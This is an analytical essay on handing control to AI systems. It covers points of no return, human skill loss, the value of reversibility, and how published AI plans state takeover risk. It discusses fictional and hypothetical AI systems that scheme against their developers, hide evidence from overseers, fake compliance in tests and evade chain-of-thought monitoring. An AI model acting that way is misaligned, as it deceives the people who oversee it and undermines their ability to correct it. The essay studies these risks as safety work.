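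The formal right to take back control can outlast the power, skill and knowledge needed to do so, because keeping the right takes no effort. British monarchs still have the right to refuse assent to a bill passed by Parliament, although none has done so since 1708. Power depends on working equipment, skill on regular practice, and knowledge on independent information, and people can lose all of these even if no rule changes.

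The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has the right to veto anything Safer-4 does but never uses it. The veto could be hard to use even while the committee still held it. Suppose the treaty Safer-4 negotiated contained a clause that would slowly strip people of influence. The members would have to spot the clause in a text too complex for them, with Safer-4 as their main adviser. They would have to maintain their objection while Safer-4 explained why they were wrong, which they have never managed before. They would also need someone else to renegotiate the treaty, when human diplomats had little recent practice. If Safer-4 refused to withdraw from the treaty, they would have to order an army of superintelligent systems to stand down.

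Safer-4 is loyal in the story, so it would obey a veto, but the members have no way to make it obey. People would be in the same position under what Redwood Research calls full deference.

People need less skill to take back the work if an older AI system can do part of it. When OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, it asks the leadership to shelve Agent-4, bring back the older Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent successor. A company can do this if it has kept an older system that it trusts and that can still do the job. But the older system may not be able to understand the work its successor leaves behind. Agent-3, for example, already can't read the internal "language" in which Agent-4 thinks.

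Knowledge is probably the hardest of the four to keep, and hospitals have had trouble keeping it even when the AI system was simple and wasn't concealing anything. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, discusses a model that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers tested the model and found that, given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who wouldn't, it rated the right one as the higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Routine use had not exposed this weakness. A doctor can notice an absurd warning about one patient, but somebody has to collect statistics to discover that a model is somewhat wrong about thousands of them.

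### The point of no return

Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *The date of AI Takeover* that people should worry less about the day AI systems take over than about the point of no return, which may come years earlier. He defined it as the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He was thinking partly of career advice. A student planning a six-year doctorate in AI safety needs to know whether she will finish before that day, even if AI systems don't take over until five years after it.

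He gave three examples, and AI systems hold no political power in any of them. In the first, a company has a superhuman agent locked in its data centre and nobody knows how to align it. Competitors will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. In the second, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that nobody can win the political argument for slowing down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that companies and governments no longer listen to warnings.

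In the second example, people could still switch the systems off but no longer want to. Some writers on AI risk call this a soft point of no return, as opposed to a hard one, where the systems can prevent people from turning them off. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users missed the old model that the company brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI later retired it, so this was far from a point of no return. But those users were attached to a chatbot, and a government that ran its tax office and air defences on an AI system would find it much harder to give that system up.

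The main objection to Kokotajlo's essay was that a point of no return exists only relative to some means of intervening, whereas the essay treats it as a fact about the world. The critic gave the example of using a net to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground, where the moment it becomes too late depends on the strength of the net. A one-kilogram ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so a net that can absorb 19.6 units can stop the ball only within the first two seconds, and a net twice as strong can stop it within the first four. Because the point of no return depends on the net, it would be odd to calculate that point first and use it to choose how strong the net should be.

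Kokotajlo agreed, but said he had defined the point of no return relative to a "we", a group with some influence to lose. The critic objected that influence over something as complicated as the future probably doesn't vanish at any identifiable moment. In the critic's view, people lost some influence in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't put aside his other work to focus on alignment, and some when OpenAI was founded. Kokotajlo replied that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when most of that influence is gone.

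*AI 2027* shows why the objection matters. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo says that in the ending where AI systems take over, the point of no return comes around September 2027. But in the story, people have several later chances to take back control.

| Date in the story | What people see | What could still stop the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4 does brilliant research, and the safety team finds circumstantial evidence against it | Shelving Agent-4, as the safety team asks |
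| October 2027 | The Oversight Committee hears the evidence and votes six to four to keep using Agent-4 | Two members changing their votes |
| December 2027 | The economy is booming, and officials spend hours a day with Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 secretly made loyal to itself | Pulling the plug, which Agent-5 still considers a real danger |
| Mid-2030 | AI systems release biological weapons in major cities | Nothing |

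September is a reasonable date for when control can no longer be taken back if intervention depends on the safety team's memos, which the leadership is already inclined to ignore. A determined committee could still intervene after that, and even in December a president who understood the situation could probably shut Agent-5 down. The formal right and the practical power to act both remain in December, but Agent-5 keeps alarming evidence from the committee, which therefore doesn't have the knowledge that would make it want to act. The takeover becomes visible only two and a half years later.

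A planner who uses the concept of a "point of no return" should therefore say who would intervene and how. The phrase alone doesn't give a company a date to estimate and then watch for, but the company could try to do both with "the last month in which the board could replace these systems with last year's model within a week".

### Handback

AI systems might also return control without anyone forcing them to. The forum post on civilisational handoff calls this handback and gives several reasons it could happen. The systems might conclude that the handoff was a mistake by human standards, because it lacked broad support or because people had overestimated the danger from outside. They might hand back control after finishing a limited job. They might find that finishing the job would require them to become more capable or work in unfamiliar conditions, and that they couldn't make themselves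 trustworthy enough for either. Even misaligned systems might hand back control if they knew they were misaligned and were honest about that one thing.

The post describes systems with modest aims, such as dealing with a hostile superintelligence, preventing coups and protecting public debate from manipulation. They would leave larger projects, like settling space, until they understood human values better. Such a handoff has a natural end, which is missing when people simply put AI systems in charge of a company or a country. People who want to be able to take control back should therefore write down in advance what the systems are supposed to achieve and what happens once they have achieved it.

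In each of these cases, though, the AI systems decide whether to hand control back. Handback would correct an honest mistake by well-meaning systems, which is useful because people might otherwise leave such systems in charge for decades out of habit. It offers much less protection against hostile systems. A misaligned system could report its own misalignment, and developers could train for this by showing a system evidence that its aims had gone wrong and rewarding it for stepping down. But a scheming system that recognised the exercise would also step down, then behave differently when it mattered.

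The post concludes that handback is likely enough to justify people keeping their decision-making institutions during a handoff. For a government, this would mean continuing to hold elections, staff ministries and pay for courts, even if AI systems did nearly all the work.

A commenter replied that this is necessary but probably not enough, because institutions can formally survive while the people in them lose the ability to run anything. The post imagines people staying busy by advising the systems, reviewing proposals and explaining their values. The commenter argued that reviewing a solution is different from producing one. A minister who chooses among three budgets drafted by an AI system uses her judgement, but she doesn't practise drafting a budget, deciding what to cut first or carrying it through against opposition. Her ability to judge the drafts came from years of doing that work,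 so it will fade too, and her successor may never acquire it.

The commenter thought the loss would be hard to see. People first hand over the most difficult and time-consuming decisions, which are the ones that trained their judgement. Their reviews can still sound competent long after they have lost the ability to do the work. If the AI systems perform well, no crisis reveals the problem, and keeping capable humans in reserve looks increasingly wasteful. A handoff may therefore become harder to reverse the better it goes.

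### Evidence of skill loss

A study of colonoscopies is one of the few direct tests of what happens to experts when their AI system is switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors in Poland, each of whom had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors' clinics introduced an AI system that analyzes the video during the examination and flags adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the doctors had the system on some days but not on others. The researchers could therefore compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

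Across these 1,443 unassisted procedures, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the system arrived to 22.4% afterwards, a relative drop of about a fifth within three months. The confidence interval for the drop runs from roughly 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

The study was a before-and-after comparison that didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the patients or the workload. Sánchez considers the result a signal that needs testing. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on skill loss inconsistent, because a prospective trial found that using AI made doctors neither better nor worse.

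It is also unclear whether the Polish doctors lost skill or only attention. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that constant exposure to AI may leave doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If the doctors lost only attention, a handoff would be easier to reverse, because people who knew the AI system was gone for good might concentrate again within days, while relearning a forgotten skill takes much longer.

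People do forget skills over longer periods. Lenharo also describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system that didn't use AI for more than a decade. When their firm took it away, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. They had kept their jobs, titles and authority, much as the staff of a ministry might after AI systems had run it for ten years.

Younger staff may never learn the work. In a randomised trial at Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The average score was 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The assisted engineers did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to supervise an AI that writes code. But the task was short, and engineers who were told to learn from the assistant might have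 done better.

Some lost skills don't matter. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying about how colleagues trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would deal with complications, since they didn't know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can fix many of those complications without opening it. The same could happen with AI, and few people would want to preserve human skill at every task. But surgeons could give up the old technique because they could see that the new one kept working. People reversing a handoff would need the old skill because they had stopped trusting the new technology.

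The European Society for Organ Transplantation's position paper *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026) recommends periodic "AI-off" practice so that doctors keep reasoning for themselves. A government could do something similar by having officials prepare one budget in five without AI. That budget might well be worse, and the country would have to use it for a year. A company that had handed off control because a rival was three months behind would find it hard to spare even a week for this, so it would probably need an outside rule to make it practise.

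Governments can use practice to maintain skills people have already had, but nobody has ever supervised a superintelligence or run an economy that doubles in size every year. Taking control back from very advanced systems might therefore mean returning to a slower and poorer way of life that people can manage, which is one more reason they might hesitate until it was too late.

### What reversibility is worth

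The risk of a handoff depends partly on whether people can undo it. As a simplified illustration, suppose AI systems act well with probability *p*, and that if they don't, people catch the failure and undo it with probability *r*. The probability of lasting failure is then (1−*p*)(1−*r*), since the systems must go wrong and people must fail to recover.

If *p* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.8, the chance of lasting failure is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If *r* is 0, the chance is 10%. Planners could call both cases a handoff, and the AI systems are equally trustworthy in both, but lasting failure is five times as likely in the second. A company with no way of reversing its handoff would have to raise *p* from 0.9 to 0.98 to reduce the chance to 2%.

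*r* depends on all four requirements and can't be higher than the weakest of them. If a company would notice only one failure in five, *r* is at most 0.2 and the chance of lasting failure is at least 8%, even with a perfect off switch and a well-trained human staff.

The value of *r* is easy to overestimate because it is the chance of recovery when the systems have already gone wrong. A company could run a hundred shutdown drills and have its systems comply every time, which would show that the switch works when the systems cooperate. But the systems that people most need to stop are the ones that would hide the failure or resist the shutdown, and drills with well-behaved systems provide little evidence about those.

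Most plans also involve more than one handoff, since each system builds the next. A small risk at each handoff can add up to a serious one if nobody can undo a failure. For example, if each successor system has a 99% chance of being safe and failures are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is about 90% for ten systems and about 50% for 69.

The result is very different if each system makes its successor safer, as Greenblatt and Stastny expect inside their Basin of Good Deference. If the first system has a 1% chance of failing, the second 0.5%, the third 0.25%, and so on, the chance that all ten are safe is about 98%, and it barely changes however many more follow. Half of the total risk comes from the first system, which is also the one people are best able to check. But if each system were twice as likely to fail as the one before, also starting from 1%, the chance that all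 were safe would fall to about 18% after seven systems.

Failures may not be independent either. If the only risk were a single hidden flaw passed down from the first system, all ten would be safe or all ten unsafe, and the overall chance of safety would be 99% rather than 90%. However, developers would probably be using some of these systems to check the others, and systems that share a flaw are unlikely to report it. Linking the failures in this way would make it more likely that nothing goes wrong, but less likely that anyone could recover if something did.

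### When an irreversible handoff might be worth it

Making a handoff reversible usually takes time, and waiting can be dangerous too. Suppose a company could hand off today with a 10% chance of lasting failure and no way back. If it waited a year, it could reduce this to 2%, but a reckless rival might cause a catastrophe in the meantime. If the chance of that were 5%, the total risk from waiting would be about 7%, so waiting would be better. At 15%, the total would be nearly 17%, so handing off now would be better. The two options are about equally risky when the chance of the rival causing a catastrophe is 8%.

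Kokotajlo's case of an arms race on the brink of world war has this structure, and the argument is sound if the numbers are right. But the company's estimates may be unreliable. A company that wants to be first has a reason to believe that its rival is close and careless, and by that stage its forecasts may come from the same AI systems that would receive control. Handing off and waiting passively are also seldom the only options, since the company could spend the year trying to reach an agreement with its rival. In a reply to a reader of *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo warned against treating a handoff of trust to untrustworthy systems as reasonable just because someone will probably carry it out.

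With binding commitments, by contrast, irreversibility is the aim. If either the United States or China could switch off the AI systems enforcing a promise between them, the promise would be no more reliable than the governments' word.

*AI 2027* describes how two countries might bind themselves in this way. They jointly design an AI system to carry out their treaty, then replace their existing systems with it in stages while each side inspects the other. If one country backed out when the replacement was 30% complete, 30% of its infrastructure would already be running on the treaty system. Backing out gets harder with each stage, so neither side has to rely on the other's goodwill.

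In the ending where the two countries try this, their AI systems are both misaligned, and the new system carries out a bargain between those two systems at humanity's expense. The arrangement was meant to stop either government from cheating, but it also prevents them from correcting the mistake together. A safer version would let the two governments end the treaty jointly but not separately, so each would still be protected if the other changed its mind. This would work only if the system obeyed a joint order and people in both countries could still tell when to give one.

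Another argument for binding commitments came from a commenter who doubted that people could be trusted with weapons of mass destruction over the long run. For illustration, even a 0.5% annual chance of a civilisation-ending war or engineered pandemic would add up to a 78% chance over three centuries. If AI systems could remove that danger, leaving humans free to change their minds would have a downside too. But this is an argument for handing over a few specific decisions, such as whether anyone may build such weapons. A government could accept it while keeping the right to make all other decisions and staying practised at making them.

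## How openly published plans state the danger

Before people agree to a handoff, they need to know how it could fail and whether anyone could undo it. Published plans for advanced AI differ a good deal in how easily a reader can find this out. Five questions help to compare them:

- Who hands over?
- What do AI systems receive?
- Can people take it back?
- What happens if the handover fails?
- Does the warning stand beside the term, later in the text or in a footnote?

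The table applies these questions to eight documents from 2025 and 2026. Safety researchers wrote three of them: Clymer's post on passing the buck, Greenblatt and Stastny's post for Redwood Research, and the alignment roadmap published with *AI 2040* in July 2026.

Four of the documents come from companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how much of the company's research work AI agents now do. *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, appeared on the same day. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers safeguards from training to public release. The fourth is Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

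The last plan aims to avoid a handoff altogether. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence. They work at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded.

| Document | Who hands over? | What do AI systems receive? | Can people take it back? | What happens if it fails? | Where is the warning? |
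|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | An AI developer | Most software research and the remaining safety work | Human oversight no longer has much effect | People might not notice sabotage | A mild one soon after the term, stronger ones later |
| Greenblatt and Stastny, for Redwood Research | "We", mostly AI developers | Work on successors, outside dangers and strategy | Only if the systems stay corrigible | AI systems take over or cause another catastrophe | In the same sentence as the term, with a footnote |
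| *AI 2040* roadmap | A responsible company with a small lead | Management of all further AI progress | Only if the systems stay corrigible | Misaligned AI takes over | Among the plan's assumptions |
| OpenAI, on research acceleration | OpenAI's researchers | Research tasks, and by 2028 the work of a researcher | Yes, people decide whether to pause | OpenAI slows down or stops | Four paragraphs after the goal |
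| Pachocki | Nobody in particular | A growing part in developing AI | He wants people never to give up control | Humans lose control of the future | Near the start, and again beside "transition" |
| OpenAI, on frontier risk | OpenAI | Wider use in stages | Yes, OpenAI can halt research models in seconds | Incident response and disclosure | In the title |
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic and society | More autonomy as trust grows | Autonomy, yes, but not every kind of power | AI systems, or people using them, seize power | Beside the description of irrevocable power |
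| Scher and colleagues | Governments | Nothing | Governments can change the treaty's limits | Superintelligence arrives anyway, and humanity may die out | In the first sentence |

These eight documents were chosen for their relevance and are not a representative sample of the field. Three come from OpenAI, and Greenblatt worked on two of the three written by researchers. Comparing them can show what particular people disclosed and where, but not how candid planners are on average.

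None of the eight confines its main warning to a footnote. The larger differences are in what the warnings are about.

### Warnings in the two posts on deferring

Clymer states the danger early, but as an objection that he goes on to address. He opens by saying that he wants to put himself out of a job, and soon adds that the situation is "not necessarily fine" once human researchers are obsolete. After introducing his three strategies, he writes, "Handing over the reins of AI development to AI agents sounds dangerous." In the next sentence he asks when it would improve safety, and he spends the rest of the post answering that question.

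His more alarming statements come later. When he explains what passing the buck means, he says a researcher in his example would not know if the agents were faking safety results. In the next section, he says superintelligence could kill billions of people with a new biological weapon, or give a handful of political or technology bosses permanent power. He presents these as risks of superintelligence in general, so readers have to work out for themselves that a failed handover could lead to them.

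Greenblatt and Stastny warn in their third paragraph that deferring to AI systems in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying more time for safety work would be much better. This warning qualifies their own proposal, and anyone who reads for a minute will see it. At the end of their introduction, they also admit that the post doesn't give a clear picture of exactly what deferring would require.

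The word "huge" could mean a 10% chance of disaster or an 80% chance. The estimate for the favourable case, a better than 90% chance of success if deference starts well, is much easier to quote than the warning. Someone who repeated both accurately could still leave an audience thinking the plan will probably work.

### The *AI 2040* roadmap

The roadmap is more specific about the danger. It belongs to a scheme that Greenblatt published the year before in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), where he ranked plans by how much companies and governments would be willing to do. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, the most favourable, and at 75% under Plan E, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort.

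The main story of *AI 2040* describes a Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow down. The roadmap is mostly for Plan C, in which they don't, and one company with a lead of one to twelve months over its competitors has to manage with the time it has. The roadmap assumes that the company's leaders are responsible, in the sense that they will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, to reduce the risk of takeover. A member of the public might not call them responsible, however, because the roadmap also assumes that they lean towards going ahead and will accept a large chance of takeover to improve their chances of winning.

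The plan has four phases:

- **Preparation** lasts until AI makes research labour about three times as productive. Until then, AI systems are too weak to threaten humanity directly and can't speed up safety research very much.
- **Mitigation and elicitation** begins when AI systems are capable enough for scheming to be a serious concern. They are also much more useful, so the company tries to prevent catastrophes while getting as much safety work out of them as it can.
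- **The pause** in raising general capability begins, by default, at Min-H, the lowest capability at which deferring could work, and takes up most of the lead.
- **The period after the handoff** uses up what remains of the lead. AI systems now manage the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI.

Cotra estimated the speed-up in labour at Anthropic at about ten times, and even the low end of her simpler calculation was four. If her figures and the roadmap's measure the same thing, Anthropic had left the preparation phase by the autumn of 2026, within a few months of the roadmap's publication.

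How long a company can pause depends on the length of its lead. Suppose the AI systems need one month after the handoff to make their successors safe, which is the sort of figure Greenblatt and Stastny suggest. A company with a six-month lead could then pause for five months, while one with a one-month lead could not pause at all, even though it also fits the assumptions of Plan C.

The roadmap therefore doesn't promise much safety. It expects a company to go ahead in some situations where the risk is substantial but not exactly known, because it judges the danger from competitors to be greater. It then says, in the plainest sentence in any of the eight documents, that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover."

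The roadmap sketches four ways the plan could succeed, so takeover could be the single most likely outcome at, say, 35%, without being more likely than not. Few planners say that the disaster they want to prevent is arguably the most likely outcome of their own plan, and Greenblatt and his co-author had little to gain by saying so.

The roadmap also states plainly what people would give up. After the handoff, humans inside the leading project "will no longer need an overall strategy". The AI systems would pursue the four routes to success, one of which is to sabotage competitors. That route includes the possibility that the leading company takes over the world, for instance by building a military. So some outcomes that count as avoiding misaligned superintelligence would still alarm most people outside the company.

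A company that thinks a handoff is too dangerous has other options. One is whole brain emulation, which means copying human minds into computers so they can work at the speed of AI. The roadmap's guess is that this would take three to five years of enormous effort, even with help from powerful AI systems, and would be almost hopeless under Plan C. Another option is to stop making its AI more capable, let competitors overtake it, and put all its resources into safety research that could help whoever does the handoff. According to the roadmap, this may well look like the obviously moral choice in hindsight, but chief executives are unlikely to allow it.

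The document is otherwise blunt about the danger, but it uses the milder term for the more dangerous option. It calls letting competitors overtake "self immolation", which normally means burning oneself to death. A company that chose this would lose its lead and probably a lot of money, whereas a company that chose a "handoff" would risk everyone's life.

The roadmap carries a disclaimer that it is a very rough draft and should be treated as internal research notes, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on its wording. The frankest sentence about handoff is therefore in a rough supplement that few readers of *AI 2040* will open.

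### A handoff that nobody decides on

The roadmap is a recommendation, but Greenblatt and his co-author expect companies to act much less reasonably. They forecast that companies will drift past Min-H without ever deciding to hand off, while keeping people formally involved for too long because they want to stay in the loop.

If this is right, "handoff" poorly describes the most likely case, which is a gradual drift. The word suggests that someone chooses a moment and a recipient. A board can vote on a deliberate handoff, and a regulator can demand evidence beforehand, but a gradual drift has no single decision point at which they could do so.

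Suppose the staff of an AI company reject one in twenty of its AI systems' proposals in January, one in a hundred in June and one in a thousand in December. In each of those months, the chief executive could truthfully say that humans approve all important decisions and that the company has not handed off control. He might have read Greenblatt and Stastny's warning about deferring in a rush and agreed with it, but it would not have seemed to apply, because there was no particular day on which anyone at the company deferred to AI systems.

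A warning beside the term helps only people who recognise that the term describes them. The roadmap addresses this by making the handoff a deliberate act. Another solution is to define a handoff by its result, as Kokotajlo does when he dates a trust-handoff by what the AI systems could do. Under that definition, a company could have handed off control without meaning to, and its executives couldn't settle whether it had by describing their intentions.

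Outsiders would need figures to check this, and OpenAI has published some. Before June 2026, AI agents in its research organisation worked fewer hours than the people did. By mid-August, they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. But over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

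These figures suggest that people were still directing the research in the summer of 2026. If later reports showed that people rarely stepped in and that agents did most of the planning, readers could see a decision-handoff approaching even if OpenAI never announced one. The figures wouldn't show whether the agents could be trusted. OpenAI also has no legal duty to keep publishing them, though it says that it will and that the law should require it.

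### What the companies publish

OpenAI's stated goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration*, the company says the system will work under human supervision, and that people still set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. Four paragraphs after stating the goal, it admits that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve AI without needing people. It says it will slow down or stop if it can't make its systems safe enough.

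This is a serious admission for a company to make about its own main project, but the company doesn't describe what would happen to anyone else if it went ahead and was wrong. It would also decide for itself when a risk is unacceptable, while saying that democratic choices should guide whether and how to proceed.

Other OpenAI documents describe the same project differently. In their June 2026 plan, Altman and Pachocki wrote that "entirely automating everything" would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that the automated researcher should remain "steerable, accountable, and connected to people". A job advertisement, OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, seeks applicants for a team building systems that "accelerate and ultimately conduct high-quality research". Its description of the team doesn't mention supervision. These statements can all be true,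 since a system could conduct research while people supervise it, but an engineer who read only the advertisement wouldn't learn what role people are meant to keep.

Whether people can keep control depends on whether supervision works, and Pachocki is less reassuring about that than OpenAI is. OpenAI has mainly checked its models by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The company tries not to train the reasoning itself, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, are getting better at manipulating their reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

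He also doubts that any laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Near the start, he calls for "extreme caution". Near the end, he writes of "a transition to a world with incredibly intelligent machines" and immediately warns that people could lose their agency, a few could gain extreme power, and humans could lose control of the future. Mission statements that mention a transition usually leave out these dangers.

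OpenAI published the promise of supervision and the warning about supervision on the same day, in separate documents. The journalist Kahn (2026) covered them together in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. According to his headline, the company's chief scientist "warns of the risks and says he hopes for a slowdown".

*Managing frontier AI risk* covers how to keep control of models, rather than how to give it up. According to its headings, staff should contain models during research, test and monitor them during internal use, and protect against misuse and misalignment after release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and stops the work automatically if its monitors detect that a model has got online. Research jobs stop producing model output within 35 seconds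 of an order to stop.

No other document in the set is as precise about taking control back. But the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. A team that didn't realise its model was sabotaging an experiment wouldn't give that order, and Pachocki's doubts about monitoring are about whether the team would realise.

OpenAI's data also show that restricting one model may do little to slow the company down. In August 2026, it limited work on Astra, its most capable class of models, because of early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra fell by 59.2%, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI itself points out this shift and says that discussions about the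 pace of AI should consider where the spare computing power goes.

Two other OpenAI documents show how unfinished the safeguards are. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those the aviation and nuclear industries use, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". The *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so readers have to compare the two to find out what OpenAI would count as a failure.

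Anthropic comes closer to discussing a handoff explicitly. Its constitution distinguishes gradually giving AI systems more autonomy from a much larger step, giving them high-stakes power that nobody could take back. Anthropic says this step calls for extreme caution and wants to avoid it for now wherever possible. It also says that people might take this step unwisely or by accident.

The words "by accident" extend the constitution's warning beyond a deliberate handoff to the unintended drift that the roadmap predicts. But the constitution doesn't say how Anthropic would recognise that autonomy was turning into irrevocable power. Each increase in autonomy might be easy to reverse on the day the company granted it, but by the time anyone wanted to reverse the whole series, the staff who could have done so might have left.

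### The proposal to halt

Scher and colleagues describe no handoff, and they name human extinction in their first sentence. They distinguish the dangers of AI used as a tool, for example in cyberattacks or oppression, from the dangers of AI that becomes able to "permanently disempower humanity". They think people could probably survive the first kind, but that the second would plausibly lead to extinction, either because AI systems acted to prevent humans from building rivals or as a side effect of the systems pursuing other goals.

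"Disempower" is clearer than "transition" because its object shows who loses power. "Permanently" means that people could not take it back.

Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing anyone may use to train an AI model. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and monitor those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Because better algorithms could make up for less computing, the coalition would also restrict some research. To check that members comply, it would track specialised AI chips, and anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

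The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues reject a halt by the United States alone because the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That is well within the one to twelve months that a company would have under the roadmap's Plan C. The two sides largely agree about how little time there is, but MIRI concludes that governments must create more, while the roadmap is a plan for using the time available.

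Scher and colleagues also acknowledge the drawbacks of their proposal. People would go without some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They say the treaty would also create some risk of authoritarian rule, though less than the present course.

That last risk shows that a halt also hands over power, to governments and inspectors, so the five questions apply to it as well. Citizens would give a coalition authority over chips and research, and could take it back only if their governments were willing to change or leave the treaty. If the treaty failed, a secret project might build superintelligence while everyone else had stopped. Unlike a handoff to AI, though, a halt would give power to humans, and people have some experience of removing other humans from power.

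Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and that advances in AI could make it less effective. They want to stop AI before it can automate AI research. This has become harder since they wrote, because AI systems are already doing much of that work in late 2026.

### Technical posts and public statements

*AI 2040* gives some support to the idea that researchers are franker about the danger among themselves than in public. In its launch post, the AI Futures Project calls Plan A the least bad plan it knows of and stresses that the plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* presented the plan to a general audience as a way to slow the race to superintelligence. The article's list of problems starts with losing control of AI and also includes job losses and governments having too little time. Neither the post nor the article mentions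 the roadmap's statement that misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of its plan for a world without a treaty.

That isn't concealment, because the launch post and the article are about a different and safer plan. The group is also generally open about bad outcomes. As Rodriguez and Cox note, millions of people read *AI 2027*, which ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

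Some public statements are starker than anything in Clymer's post, even though Clymer was writing for people who already worry about AI. AInauten, an AI news service, reports that Paul Christiano, a technology adviser to the US government, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation and warned publicly of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He also said that OpenAI was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Scher and colleagues quote Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

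Writers on a specialist forum can expect readers who already know the worry that misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. They seldom need to repeat it, so they write "huge risks" and move on to the details. A politician's adviser who found the same post through a search engine might not know how bad "huge" was meant to be.

The technical posts are more explicit about what people would hand over. Greenblatt and Stastny say that people would no longer have control, and the roadmap says that they would no longer need a strategy. Public statements name the catastrophe more readily, but often discuss AI in general, leaving it unclear which company would have given what to which systems. For example, OpenAI has promised in a policy statement to support international standards for "preserving human control" and for deciding when development should slow or stop. Readers learn from this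 that control is at risk, but they would have to read the job advertisement to learn how much of the research OpenAI hopes its systems will eventually do.

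## Are these words euphemisms? The argument and the evidence

A euphemism is a mild word for something that would sound alarming if named plainly. Many euphemisms are harmless. When someone says that her grandmother "passed away", every listener knows what happened. But some mild names make harmful acts easier to take part in, which the psychologist Albert Bandura called "euphemistic labelling". He counted it among the ways ordinary people switch off the guilt that would otherwise hold them back. A pilot who "services a target", for example, doesn't have to tell himself that he is bombing people. Bandura also applied the term to sentences that leave out who did the harm.

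Mild names could affect both the people who build AI and the people who have to live with it. An engineer may be more comfortable with her work if it is called "preparing the handoff" than if it is called preparing to make her company's AI systems impossible to stop. A voter may approve of a "transition" without asking who would govern afterward.

The charge that the planners' words are euphemisms needs four premises:

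1. The act risks a permanent loss of control to AI systems.
2. The ordinary sense of the word suggests something routine that people can undo.
3. Readers absorb that ordinary sense.
4. A plainer term is available.

The charge of euphemism fails if any of these premises is false. An act with no serious risk needs no softening, and a mild word can't mislead readers who ignore its ordinary sense. If every alternative is worse, it is hard to object to the planners' choice.

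### How dangerous the act is

A programmer who lets Claude Code choose her file structures has made a handoff in Kokotajlo's sense, but nobody loses control of anything important. A large trust-handoff, however, by definition gives AI systems the ability to take over if they try. People could reverse it only if they had kept the power, skill and knowledge to do so.

The planners don't dispute this. In Redwood Research's post on deference, Greenblatt and Stastny write that deferring fully to AI systems "sounds (and is!) very scary". They expect this to lead companies to deny that they are doing it. By denying it, a company could avoid having to show that its systems were aligned enough to deserve full deference. It might then defer only where this was profitable, such as in research on better models, and keep people in charge of safety strategy even if its AI systems would do that job better.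 Greenblatt and Stastny think such a company would take most of the risk of deference and miss much of the benefit.

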